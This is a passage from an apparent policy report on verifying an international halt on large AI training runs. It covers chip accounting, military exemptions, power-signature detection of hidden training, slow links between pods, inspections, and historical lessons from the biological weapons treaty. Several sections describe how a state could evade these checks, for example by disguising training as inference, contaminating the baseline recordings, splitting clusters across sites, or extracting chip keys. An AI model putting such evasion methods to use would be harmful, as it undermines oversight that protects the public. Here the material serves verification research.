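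Two per cent is also better than outsiders can manage today. For Nvidia, the maker it knows best, Epoch AI divides reported revenue by estimated prices. It put sales of H100s and the closely related H200s in the third quarter of 2024 at 791,000, with a 90 per cent range from 676,000 to 930,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the range is about twice the bottom for most of its estimates. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error that had added about a million H100-equivalents to its figures on who owns the chips. The error was 5 per cent of the total, two and a half times the gap in the example. Inspectors with access to factory records should do much better, though nobody has tried it.

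How accurate would the accounts have to be? The smallest worrying number of chips depends on how long a secret cluster could run before someone noticed:

worrying number = FLOP limit ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × seconds before detection)

If detection takes 100 days, about 116 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in that time, and about 11,600 could reach 10^26. A count of 20 million chips would have to be accurate to 0.06 per cent to show that 11,600 were missing, and a hundred times more accurate to show that 116 were. Chip accounting could therefore limit the size of a secret program, but it could not prove on its own that everyone was obeying a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

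### What a military exemption does to the balance

Suppose a country has acquired 5 million H100-equivalents, certified the destruction of 100,000, and declared 4.5 million in company data centres, leaving 400,000 unaccounted for. Under rules that cover every owner, the government has to find them or explain the gap. But if military chips are exempt from the count, it can say the army has them. Rivals couldn't tell whether that was true, because they would know only that the exempt chips and the missing ones add up to 400,000.

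The claim wouldn't sound absurd, because El Capitan and the planned Solstice system, both at American government laboratories, would together have the computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. Public data are little help in checking it, because the ledger in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers large American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers but has no separate entry for armed forces.

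An exemption would also help people hiding chips from their own government. A company that had sold 50,000 chips on the black market could produce papers showing a transfer to a classified project, and its auditors might lack the clearance to check. The army could also keep buying chips after the halt began, so the number of exempt chips would have no upper limit.

Even a halt that binds only companies requires a count of military chips, because inspectors otherwise couldn't know whether companies had declared all of theirs. Drafters could exempt armed forces from the training limit but still require them to register their chips. Defence ministries may see this as little better than being bound by the limit, because a rival could still learn from the register how much computing power they had.

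### Declaring a total without locations

As a compromise, each state could declare the total number of its military chips but keep their locations secret. The subtraction would then work again, and the military would not have to give its enemies a list of targets.

A single total for military chips would expose some kinds of cheating. If a state understated its military holdings, the difference would appear as unaccounted stock, provided the production figures were accurate. If it overstated them, it could hide chips missing elsewhere. For example, a country with 300,000 military chips and another 400,000 missing could declare 700,000 military chips.

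Sampling would make that trick risky. The government could hand over an encrypted list of serial numbers that it couldn't change later. Inspectors would pick entries at random, and the government would decrypt only those and bring the chips to a neutral building. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing and inspectors ask for n chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 2 per cent missing, 150 requests give a 95 per cent chance. With 400,000 of 700,000 missing, five requests would be enough. The army would have to wipe the chips and take servers out of service for a few days, which would be inconvenient but reveal little.

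Sampling would show that the chips exist and that the state controls them, but not what they are used for. Staff at a secret training centre could unplug a few servers and send them in like any other site. A rival would therefore have to assume that the whole declared pool was being used for training. At the rate used here, 300,000 H100-equivalents could perform almost 10^28 FLOP in a year, about 19 times the company's 5 × 10^26 run in the earlier example. A declared total helps a rival work out how bad a breach could be, but it gives little reassurance unless the total is small or inspectors can also check what the chips are doing.

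### Finding an undeclared data centre

If the balance shows a gap, someone has to look for the missing chips, and the chance of finding them depends mostly on how many are in one place. Scher and colleagues rate the detection methods by cluster size. The table lists the methods they consider very useful to foreign verifiers, apart from compulsory reporting, and the deadline they would set for registering clusters of each size.

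| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Very useful methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power data, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | The same as for 1,000 |
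| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

Each deadline, for clusters from 1,000 chips down to 16, falls at about when a cluster of that size could first pass 10^24 FLOP. The largest clusters could pass it within hours, so someone would have to be watching them before the halt began. Scher and colleagues want states to start looking for clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the halt.

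On these ratings, satellites and power data work well for finding clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000, satellites are only somewhat useful and power data is no longer useful. Scher and colleagues based the ratings on judgement, since nobody has run a trial in which one team hid clusters and another looked for them.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need substations and heavy transmission lines, and they give off a lot of heat. Even burying the lines would involve visible construction. A cheat might instead put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

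The 400,000 missing chips would be very hard to hide at a single site. The largest known data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch's figures, chips draw about two-thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. The site would therefore need over 500 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

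If the cheat divided the chips among 40 sites, each would need about 13 megawatts. With 400 sites, each would need 1.3 megawatts, which wouldn't stand out in an industrial district or on a large military base. Training across many sites is slower and more difficult, but Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could do a large run together. More sites also need more technicians, which makes it more likely that someone will talk. Scher and colleagues rate only records and whistleblowers as very useful to foreigners at every size in the table, but armed forces are unusually good at keeping people quiet.

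### Chips made before the halt

Most of the stock of AI chips is new, which makes it easier to trace. Sales have grown so fast that, according to Epoch, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all the AI computing power ever sold. Most of the invoices and buyers should therefore still exist.

Old and broken chips are harder to count. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and its sales database doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Nobody was certifying the destruction of chips in 2023. If 2 per cent of a stock of 22 million went to recyclers before the halt, 440,000 chips would appear to be missing even if nobody had hidden any. A government with a secret cluster could also claim that its missing chips had been recycled. Negotiators might agree on an allowance for chips scrapped before the halt, but a cheat could then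 keep as many chips as the allowance covered.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling into China is already larger than the 2 per cent error in the example. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent.

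One of Epoch's cases resembles a small chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none of these reached China, so the gap does not prove where the chips went.

Trade statistics can reveal gaps too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A treaty body could make the same comparison for every pair of countries at almost no cost and without entering any buildings.

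Chinese owners would have to declare their smuggled chips for the worldwide count to be complete. A halt would probably need to offer them an amnesty, and the United States would have to accept that China keeps hardware it obtained in breach of American export controls. Without an amnesty, owners would have a reason to hide chips even if they were using them lawfully under the halt.

### Chinese production

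China's own chips make up a smaller share of the total, but their number is less certain. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, though that could still be several hundred thousand H100-equivalents. Epoch warns readers not to take its error ranges for Huawei's chips "too literally". The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because so much of the infrastructure is opaque.

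Inspectors would need access to Chinese fabs and memory plants to get a better count. Beijing would want something in return, probably the production records of Nvidia and its suppliers, since 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and only about 10 per cent to China. Many of the most important fabs and packaging plants are in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would not want it to sign a treaty as a state, so negotiators would have to arrange inspections there without settling its status.

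A secret chip factory is a less immediate worry. New manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. A six-month halt is therefore well protected against this risk, but a ten-year halt would need continuing checks on sales of chipmaking equipment.

### Better algorithms

If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year, a job that took 10,000 chips at the start of a halt would need about 370 after three years, far too few for satellites to find. A gap in the chip count that negotiators thought tolerable when they signed would by then be dangerous, even if nobody had made another chip. Negotiators could lower the training limit and count smaller clusters, but each change would restrict more harmless users and probably require another round of bargaining with the defence ministries.

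### Chips that report their own location

Location checks could keep the register accurate between inspections. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area. Scher and Thiergart point out that this may reveal only a chip's general location, which should suit armed forces. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else, and Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips could stop a determined state from extracting it.

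Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check on advanced American chips sold abroad. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (July 2026) still listed the lack of a permanent legal framework among the gaps in American chip controls.

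The bill and the software both target smuggling, and an export rule would not cover chips the Pentagon buys domestically. Many military chips also sit on isolated networks and cannot respond to an outside server. For those, inspectors would have to bring their own timing equipment onto the base, or count the chips by hand and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart say that hand counts and cameras could start immediately because they need no new technology, but the military would have to let inspectors in.

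## How can inspectors check a classified data centre?

Inspectors who know that a base holds 10,000 AI chips still have to check how the chips are used. At a classified site, they must confirm that no chips are used for prohibited training, and do so without learning what the chips are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, breaks such a task into smaller claims. Inspectors must verify that the host's account of its computing is true, that the rules allow the work it describes, and that the known chips do no other work. A further claim, that no hidden data centres exist, depends on counting and finding chips.

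Inspectors have little margin for error. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, the ministry's 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. A training run at a limit of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.3 per cent of that, so inspectors who accounted for 99 per cent of the year's computing would still leave room for three forbidden runs. False alarms are a problem too, because each one gives inspectors a reason to ask for more access and the ministry a reason to accuse them of spying.

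### Power and heat

The current a chip draws depends on the arithmetic it is doing, and training gives the current a recognisable rhythm because the software updates the weights at intervals. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces of the current in one Nvidia H200. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on.

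*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) then examines four ways of disguising training as inference. Its first test caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth was a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, but a second test that looked for individual weight updates raised it to at least 98 per cent. Low-rank adaptation is a kind of post-training that takes little compute, so this weakness matters more for a limit on post-training than for a ban on large new models.

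Kimpson tested another approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. An inspector records the current a chip draws during permitted work and later flags anything that looks different, so inspectors don't have to guess the host's tricks in advance. On one H200, the method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, sensors on all 10,000 of the ministry's chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, though, because a large training run would trigger thousands of sensors at once.

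The initial recording is the weak point. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were doing during the recording. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting them read the code then, and again after any major change. The inspectors might come from a neutral country, or live on site with limited contact with home. Kimpson's experiment also used a single chip and a very small model, and did not include a host who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector.

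Even an electric-current sensor can leak secrets. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the useful signal below about 20 kilohertz, so the parties could agree on a slower sensor, but it might still reveal more than an army wants to disclose.

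A single meter for the whole site would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector that searches a data centre's total power draw for the regular pattern of one dominant training job. The paper relies on simulated power traces, so the detector still needs testing on a real data centre. A thermal camera outside the fence would be a cruder tool. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the camera can show that a hall is busy, but not whether it is training a model.

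### Slower links between chips

To train one large model, thousands of chips must keep exchanging gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model's weights. But a small group of chips can answer questions on its own and send out only text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

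Training sends far more data out of a pod than inference does. A pod that generates 128,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs to send out about half a megabyte a second. One full set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is two terabytes. Sending that at half a megabyte a second would take about 45 days, and a normal training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. However, developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training may defeat the method.

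Inspectors would check the cables and switches and install cameras. They would learn the number of chips and the layout of the hall, but would not see any code. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that these checks could be ready in less than a year with existing technology. The limits on link speed might rule out work with images and video, which needs faster links, so an army that uses AI to analyse drone footage would object.

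A pod can still train a model by itself. At the rate used above, 128 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP, the post-training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in nine days. They would take about 90 days to reach 10^24 and two and a half years to complete the ministry's 10^25 run. Pods of 16 H100s would be much slower, but each would have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, barely enough to run a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. Slow links therefore protect well against runs far above the limit but poorly against runs just above it.

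### Re-running declared work

The ministry could instead log everything its chips do, save copies of any model in training, and let inspectors rerun random pieces of the work. If a piece gives the same result, that part of the log is probably true. Baker and colleagues propose doing the reruns in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors' side would supply and operate the computers. The host would control the room around them, search people on their way out, and allow little more than a pass or fail result to leave the building.

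Inspectors need more checks to detect a smaller hidden run. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all the ministry's chips for about 3.2 per cent of a year. If re-running exposed every false entry, 93 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A run of 10^24 FLOP would require about 940 checks for the same chance.

A host may keep an honest log that still doesn't match the chips' activity. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so in an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP used 1.5 × 10^25. A cheating host could claim the same overhead but use the extra computation for a secret model. To counter this, Baker and colleagues would hold hosts to a high standard of efficiency, with technical help for those that struggled to meet it. They also warn that a host might forge records of work it never did, which would take further tests to catch.

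If the trusted cluster works, the inspectors learn almost nothing about the ministry's models. But the ministry must first load its code, weights and data, including the war plans in the example, onto machines that a rival helped to supply. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to postpone this step. Inspectors would record the time and a hash of all data going in and out of the ministry's own cluster. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. It does not reveal the data, but it no longer matches if someone alters the data. If inspectors later had doubts about a job, the ministry would have to produce data that matched the recorded hashes, and someone would still have to judge whether the job was allowed.

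Re-running is less mature than slow links. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that it was one to five years away, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed building trusted clusters as an open problem.

### Devices on or beside the chip

Chips could also produce evidence of the work they do. A security feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a program that both sides have approved process data that neither side can see in full. With both features, inspectors could learn one fact, such as whether a run passed 10^24 FLOP, while everything else stayed secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried confidential computing in a pilot of AI safety tests with Anthropic.

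A defence ministry would be a much tougher opponent than the participants in that pilot. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and how Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's security technologies in 2024. Makers usually cannot repair such flaws in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

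Some methods use readings that chips already provide. One such method identified training with 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of chip, but caught only 43 per cent of cases where training was disguised in one particular way (Kimpson, Rahman and Tajdari). On a closed base, the defence ministry would also control the software that passes on the readings, so inspectors could not assume they were accurate.

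Placing a secure processor beside each existing chip would avoid having to redesign the chip. Scher and Thiergart described sealing the two in a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, and thought that one version could be designed and tested in under two years. Production would take longer. Both sides would have to be sure that the box had no backdoor, and few generals would want their command systems to contain a self-destruct device that a rival had helped to approve.

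### Inspectors who stay on site

Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to data centres until chips with tamper-resistant monitoring exist. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. However, those inspectors work for the US government, not for a foreign or international body.

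The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer match, because it let the United States and the Soviet Union each station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. For 13 years, Americans lived beside the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. The inspectors watched the gates, a practice known as portal monitoring, and could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they did not have free access to the production halls. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that partly resembled a banned one, so the Americans used an X-ray machine to tell them apart.

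Portal monitoring would suit chips because someone has to carry them through a gate. Inspectors could keep the ministry's stock at 10,000 chips without entering the hall, and would learn little except the pattern of deliveries. But unlike a missile, which has to leave the factory on a vehicle, a trained model can leave through a cable or in someone's pocket. Monitoring the gates would therefore limit how much training a base could do, but not what it trains. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that joint monitoring of this kind could be ready for data centres within two years.

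### Switching the chips off

Verified shutdown is the simplest method and reveals the least. The operator disconnects the chips from the mains and from backup generators, and inspectors use seals, meters or cameras to confirm that they stay off. The ministry's 10,000 chips and their cooling would normally draw about 13 megawatts, so the drop in power use should be obvious. Inspectors would still need to look for hidden cables. Scher and Thiergart rated verified shutdown feasible within a year.

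Shutdown stops the ministry's inference as well as its training. The ministry might accept this for spare chips, but not for those running its intelligence tools. Any ordinary computers in the same building need a separate power supply so that payroll and email keep working. Shutdown is therefore most useful as a fallback, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

### What may a host hide?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting secret sites. Any member can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site in another member's territory. The host has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used the procedure. A defence ministry that signed a similar rule would have little experience to draw on.

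The convention allows managed access, which lets a host protect secrets while still showing that it complies. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have inspectors choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering every room. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

Drafters could not copy these rules unchanged. Logging off a computer hardly affects a search for nerve gas, but in an AI data centre it would stop the activity the inspectors had come to measure. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it into the site. Chemicals can leave traces for much longer than that, but the ministry could stop a training run, copy the weights onto a drive and wipe the machines in an afternoon. Moving 10,000 chips past inspectors at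 the exits would be far harder, so a challenge inspection would be better at finding an undeclared cluster than at catching a forbidden run.

A halt agreement could let the ministry running the data centre cover its screens and keep its files closed, but forbid it to stop jobs or delete logs once it learned of an inspection. The halt would also need sensors that were running before the inspectors arrived.

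A national security exclusion gives a host country much more freedom than managed access does. The United States has one in its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, an agreement in force since 2009 that widened the agency's access to American nuclear activities. The exclusion covers "activities with direct national security significance" and associated places and information. The US government decides what qualifies, and can offer managed access instead but does not have to.

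The exclusion did little harm to nuclear inspections, because everyone knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and nobody expected the agency to prove otherwise. The same clause would do much more harm to a halt on AI training, because inspectors would be trying to show that no forbidden training was taking place anywhere, and the government could close the most likely sites to them.

### Asking the people who work there

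Some violations are too small for any of these instruments to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the new algorithms used in two well-known models. If a halt also restricts research, inspectors have to rely largely on researchers to report violations. Large projects involve many people who could do so. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

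Inspectors could interview employees, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at chemical sites. To protect secrets, the parties could agree on a short list of questions, such as whether the person has worked on a run above 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues also propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could use a screen that neither side's officials could see to check what their employer had declared about their work.

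Auditors could also work inside the laboratory full-time. Scher suggests using AI to screen all code and pass on only signs of a violation, though inspectors would have to check that the laboratory submitted everything. Human auditors could leak more because they would see more. Baker and colleagues, citing an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, raise the possibility of physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it.

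Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology and could start soon after a halt was agreed.

Defence secrecy makes all of this less reliable. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could confine a violation to a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance. Defence laboratories already vet their staff and divide secret work so that each person knows only part of it. An engineer who prepared data for a forbidden training run might truthfully tell an inspector that he had never seen one. Others might know more but fear prison if they misjudged what the treaty allowed them to say.

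Inspectors might not know whom to interview. Baker and colleagues would check staff lists against publications and social media, but people in secret programs may leave few public traces. Scher proposes monitored computers and workplaces without personal phones to stop researchers from evading the rules. A defence laboratory that runs this system itself can also use it to spot employees who contact inspectors. The laboratory probably has good records of who entered which room and when, and these would help inspectors if the laboratory shared them unaltered.

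Lie detectors are unlikely to solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. And as AI takes over more of the research, a secret program will need fewer people who might reveal it.

### What inspectors could establish under each version

A list of permitted state uses also makes the technical checks harder. If the ministry may train radar models, detecting training no longer proves a violation. Inspectors would have to include permitted training in their recordings of normal work, which could stop the monitor from detecting training, as it did in Kimpson's test. They could rely on slow links if every permitted run was small enough for one pod. For larger runs, they would need to examine the code and data or re-run part of the work.

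The table assumes that inspectors may use these methods at every site the halt covers.

| Version | What an inspector could establish | What an inspector could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial-only halt | Whether companies' declared chips are doing only permitted work | What ministries train on exempt chips, including any they lease in a company's data centre |
| Comprehensive halt | Whether shut-down military chips stay off; whether slow links prevent runs far above the limit; whether declared chips show signs of training | Whether one pod has slowly trained a model just above the limit; whether a small team is doing banned research on a few chips |
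| Halt with permitted state uses | Whether training is taking place and roughly how large a run the chips and links allow; what the model is, if the host permits code review or re-running | Without that access, whether a declared radar model is really a general one; in any case, how the ministry intends to use it |

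## What did the biological and chemical weapons treaties permit for defence?

Testing masks, detectors and vaccines against chemical and biological weapons sometimes requires the real agent. The two treaties that ban these weapons therefore each have a protective exception, which allows otherwise banned work when it serves defence against them. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, whether the work is allowed depends mainly on its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how much of the most dangerous agents a state may hold and where it may make them. An AI halt that let states train "defensive" models would need a similar exception.

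### The biological convention's test of purpose

Article I of the biological convention bans members from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins unless both the type and the amount are justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" covers vaccines and other preventive medicine. The article gives no figure for a justified quantity. Its second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for defence.

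Britain had proposed a stricter treaty, with on-site checks and a ban on research aimed at producing the weapons. American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The final text doesn't mention research, and the convention has no inspectorate.

Without inspectors, outsiders had to infer a program's purpose from its research. In the Federation of American Scientists paper *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Leitenberg recalls examining in 1970 whether offensive and defensive research had different characteristics. He decided that an observer could perhaps tell them apart, but mostly by relying on what the observer already knew or suspected about the country's whole program, which he admits was circular. American policy since 1969 had also allowed research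 into the offensive aspects of germ warfare where defence required it, so the United States could hardly treat such research as proof of another country's guilt.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight of them were reserve plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Part of the program operated under the name Biopreparat, which outsiders knew as a state pharmaceutical complex that developed vaccines. This was a good cover because, as Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, vaccine makers also grow dangerous germs in large quantities.

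No reading of "protective" could justify thousands of tons. The vague wording made the cover story easier to tell, but a numerical limit would not have stopped the program, because nobody had the right to inspect the plants. Western governments learned the program's scale only after a laboratory director defected in 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed.

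Soviet officials also distrusted the American renunciation of biological weapons. The United States gave up its weapons in 1969 and let American and foreign reporters watch as it disposed of the stocks. A Soviet delegation toured the former weapons laboratories in 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists in compulsory briefings that the American program was continuing. In one version, Washington had closed the government laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Under a commercial-only AI halt, a rival would suspect the reverse, that the work might move from companies to the army. The problem is the same in both cases because nobody could inspect the places to which the work had supposedly moved.

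Historians disagree about how much this suspicion mattered. Zilinskas treats it as an important influence on the Soviet decision to violate the treaty, although he thinks senior intelligence officials must have known it was false. American agencies had encouraged the suspicion until mid-1971 by using a double agent to pass on false reports of a secret program. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and concluded that the false reports had no effect on that decision.

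Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed, and Russia agreed that year to open its military biological sites to visits. Talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996, and in 2014 Leitenberg reported that the three main military laboratories were still closed to visitors. According to Zilinskas, senior officials under Vladimir Putin went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been strictly defensive.

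The Washington Post identified construction at one of the military sites, Sergiev Posad-6, that looked like new laboratories for the most dangerous germs, according to Pandora Report (2024). A country would need such laboratories either to develop vaccines against those germs or to turn them into weapons, so the site's purpose is still ambiguous.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

*U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), published in the New York Times on 4 September 2001, revealed three secret American projects, all of which the government called defensive.

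In Clear Vision, which ran from 1997 to 2000, the CIA studied a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. It tried to buy one and failed, so it had a replica built and tested how well it scattered harmless substitutes. The replica had no fuse and could not have worked as a weapon. In Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory produced about a kilogram of harmless bacteria similar to anthrax. Jefferson included a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997, after Russia's vaccine failed to protect hamsters against it. The Pentagon had asked Russia for a sample but never received one, and it wanted to test the American vaccine against the strain.

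Government lawyers disagreed most about Clear Vision. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House decided that the tests were lawful because the intent was defensive. A State Department official replied that the treaty bans developing weapons for any reason, so even a partial model of a germ bomb was forbidden. Enemark sides with the State Department. He argues that the exception for protective purposes appears only in the paragraph on germs and toxins, and that the paragraph on weapons depends on what an object is "designed" to do, regardless of how its owner intends to use it.

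The United States had read that paragraph differently when another member, on joining, reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment the ban covered. Washington objected that the ban covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that they were meant to be capable of the forbidden use. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments that few items would meet these criteria. American criminal law is looser still, because it exempts delivery systems held for protective purposes, which the treaty does not. Enemark suggests that this difference may have led officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate.

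Enemark considers Bacchus questionable at best and Jefferson probably lawful, since it would copy a known threat in order to develop a defence. He adds that the public record of the projects comes almost entirely from the three reporters. The treaty is hard to apply to these projects because type, quantity and purpose support different conclusions. Jefferson was a plan to make a gram or less of bacteria, but of a very dangerous type. Bacchus made far more of something harmless, in a plant that could have made anthrax instead, and Clear Vision used no banned agent.

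Supervision inside the government was weak as well. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the Nevada factory, and nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. Members of the convention had agreed in 1986 and 1991 to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programs, but Enemark found that the American declarations mentioned none of the three projects. A foreign government had little chance of judging the purpose of the work if the president's own staff did not know its full extent.

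Other governments said little in public, according to *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001). One European official worried that the projects would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate. A former general counsel of the American arms control agency called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, told the New York Times that the research was "foolish, but not illegal". The convention had nobody with the authority to decide whether the research was legal.

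### A defence exception with no ceiling

US federal spending on biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to $7.6 billion in 2005, after anthrax letters sent to politicians and journalists killed five people. Enemark accepts that most of the money went on clearly benign work such as detectors and training for emergency crews. He is more worried about "threat assessment", in which scientists explore what an attacker might do.

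Official views of what counted as defence also changed. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent or easier to spread. Fifteen years later, with the treaty's text unchanged, an official at a new federal biodefence centre summarised its planned tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." Yet in 2005 the State Department cited Chinese military papers on airborne bacteria as describing technology that could serve an offensive programme.

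Enemark sees a risk that planners will keep imagining new threats and creating them to study them, leaving the country in an arms race with itself. Real protection can also alarm a rival, because an army that has vaccinated its troops is better placed to launch an attack as well as to survive one. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American officials found that captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against anthrax, which was one reason they feared that Iraq might use it.

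### The failed protocol and the current talks

Members of the biological convention spent the late 1990s negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The draft would have required them to declare sites capable of weapons work, accept visits to those sites and allow investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, weeks before the newspaper report. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate at a conference, which then adjourned for a year.

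Officials told Miller and colleagues that keeping the biodefence projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. A Pentagon spokesperson denied any connection, but said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. Many security officials thought inspections would show enemies where the United States was most vulnerable. The Ohio laboratory that was to make the Jefferson anthrax would probably have been open to inspectors. The protective exception therefore left the work ambiguous and gave the government a reason to resist inspections that might have clarified its purpose.

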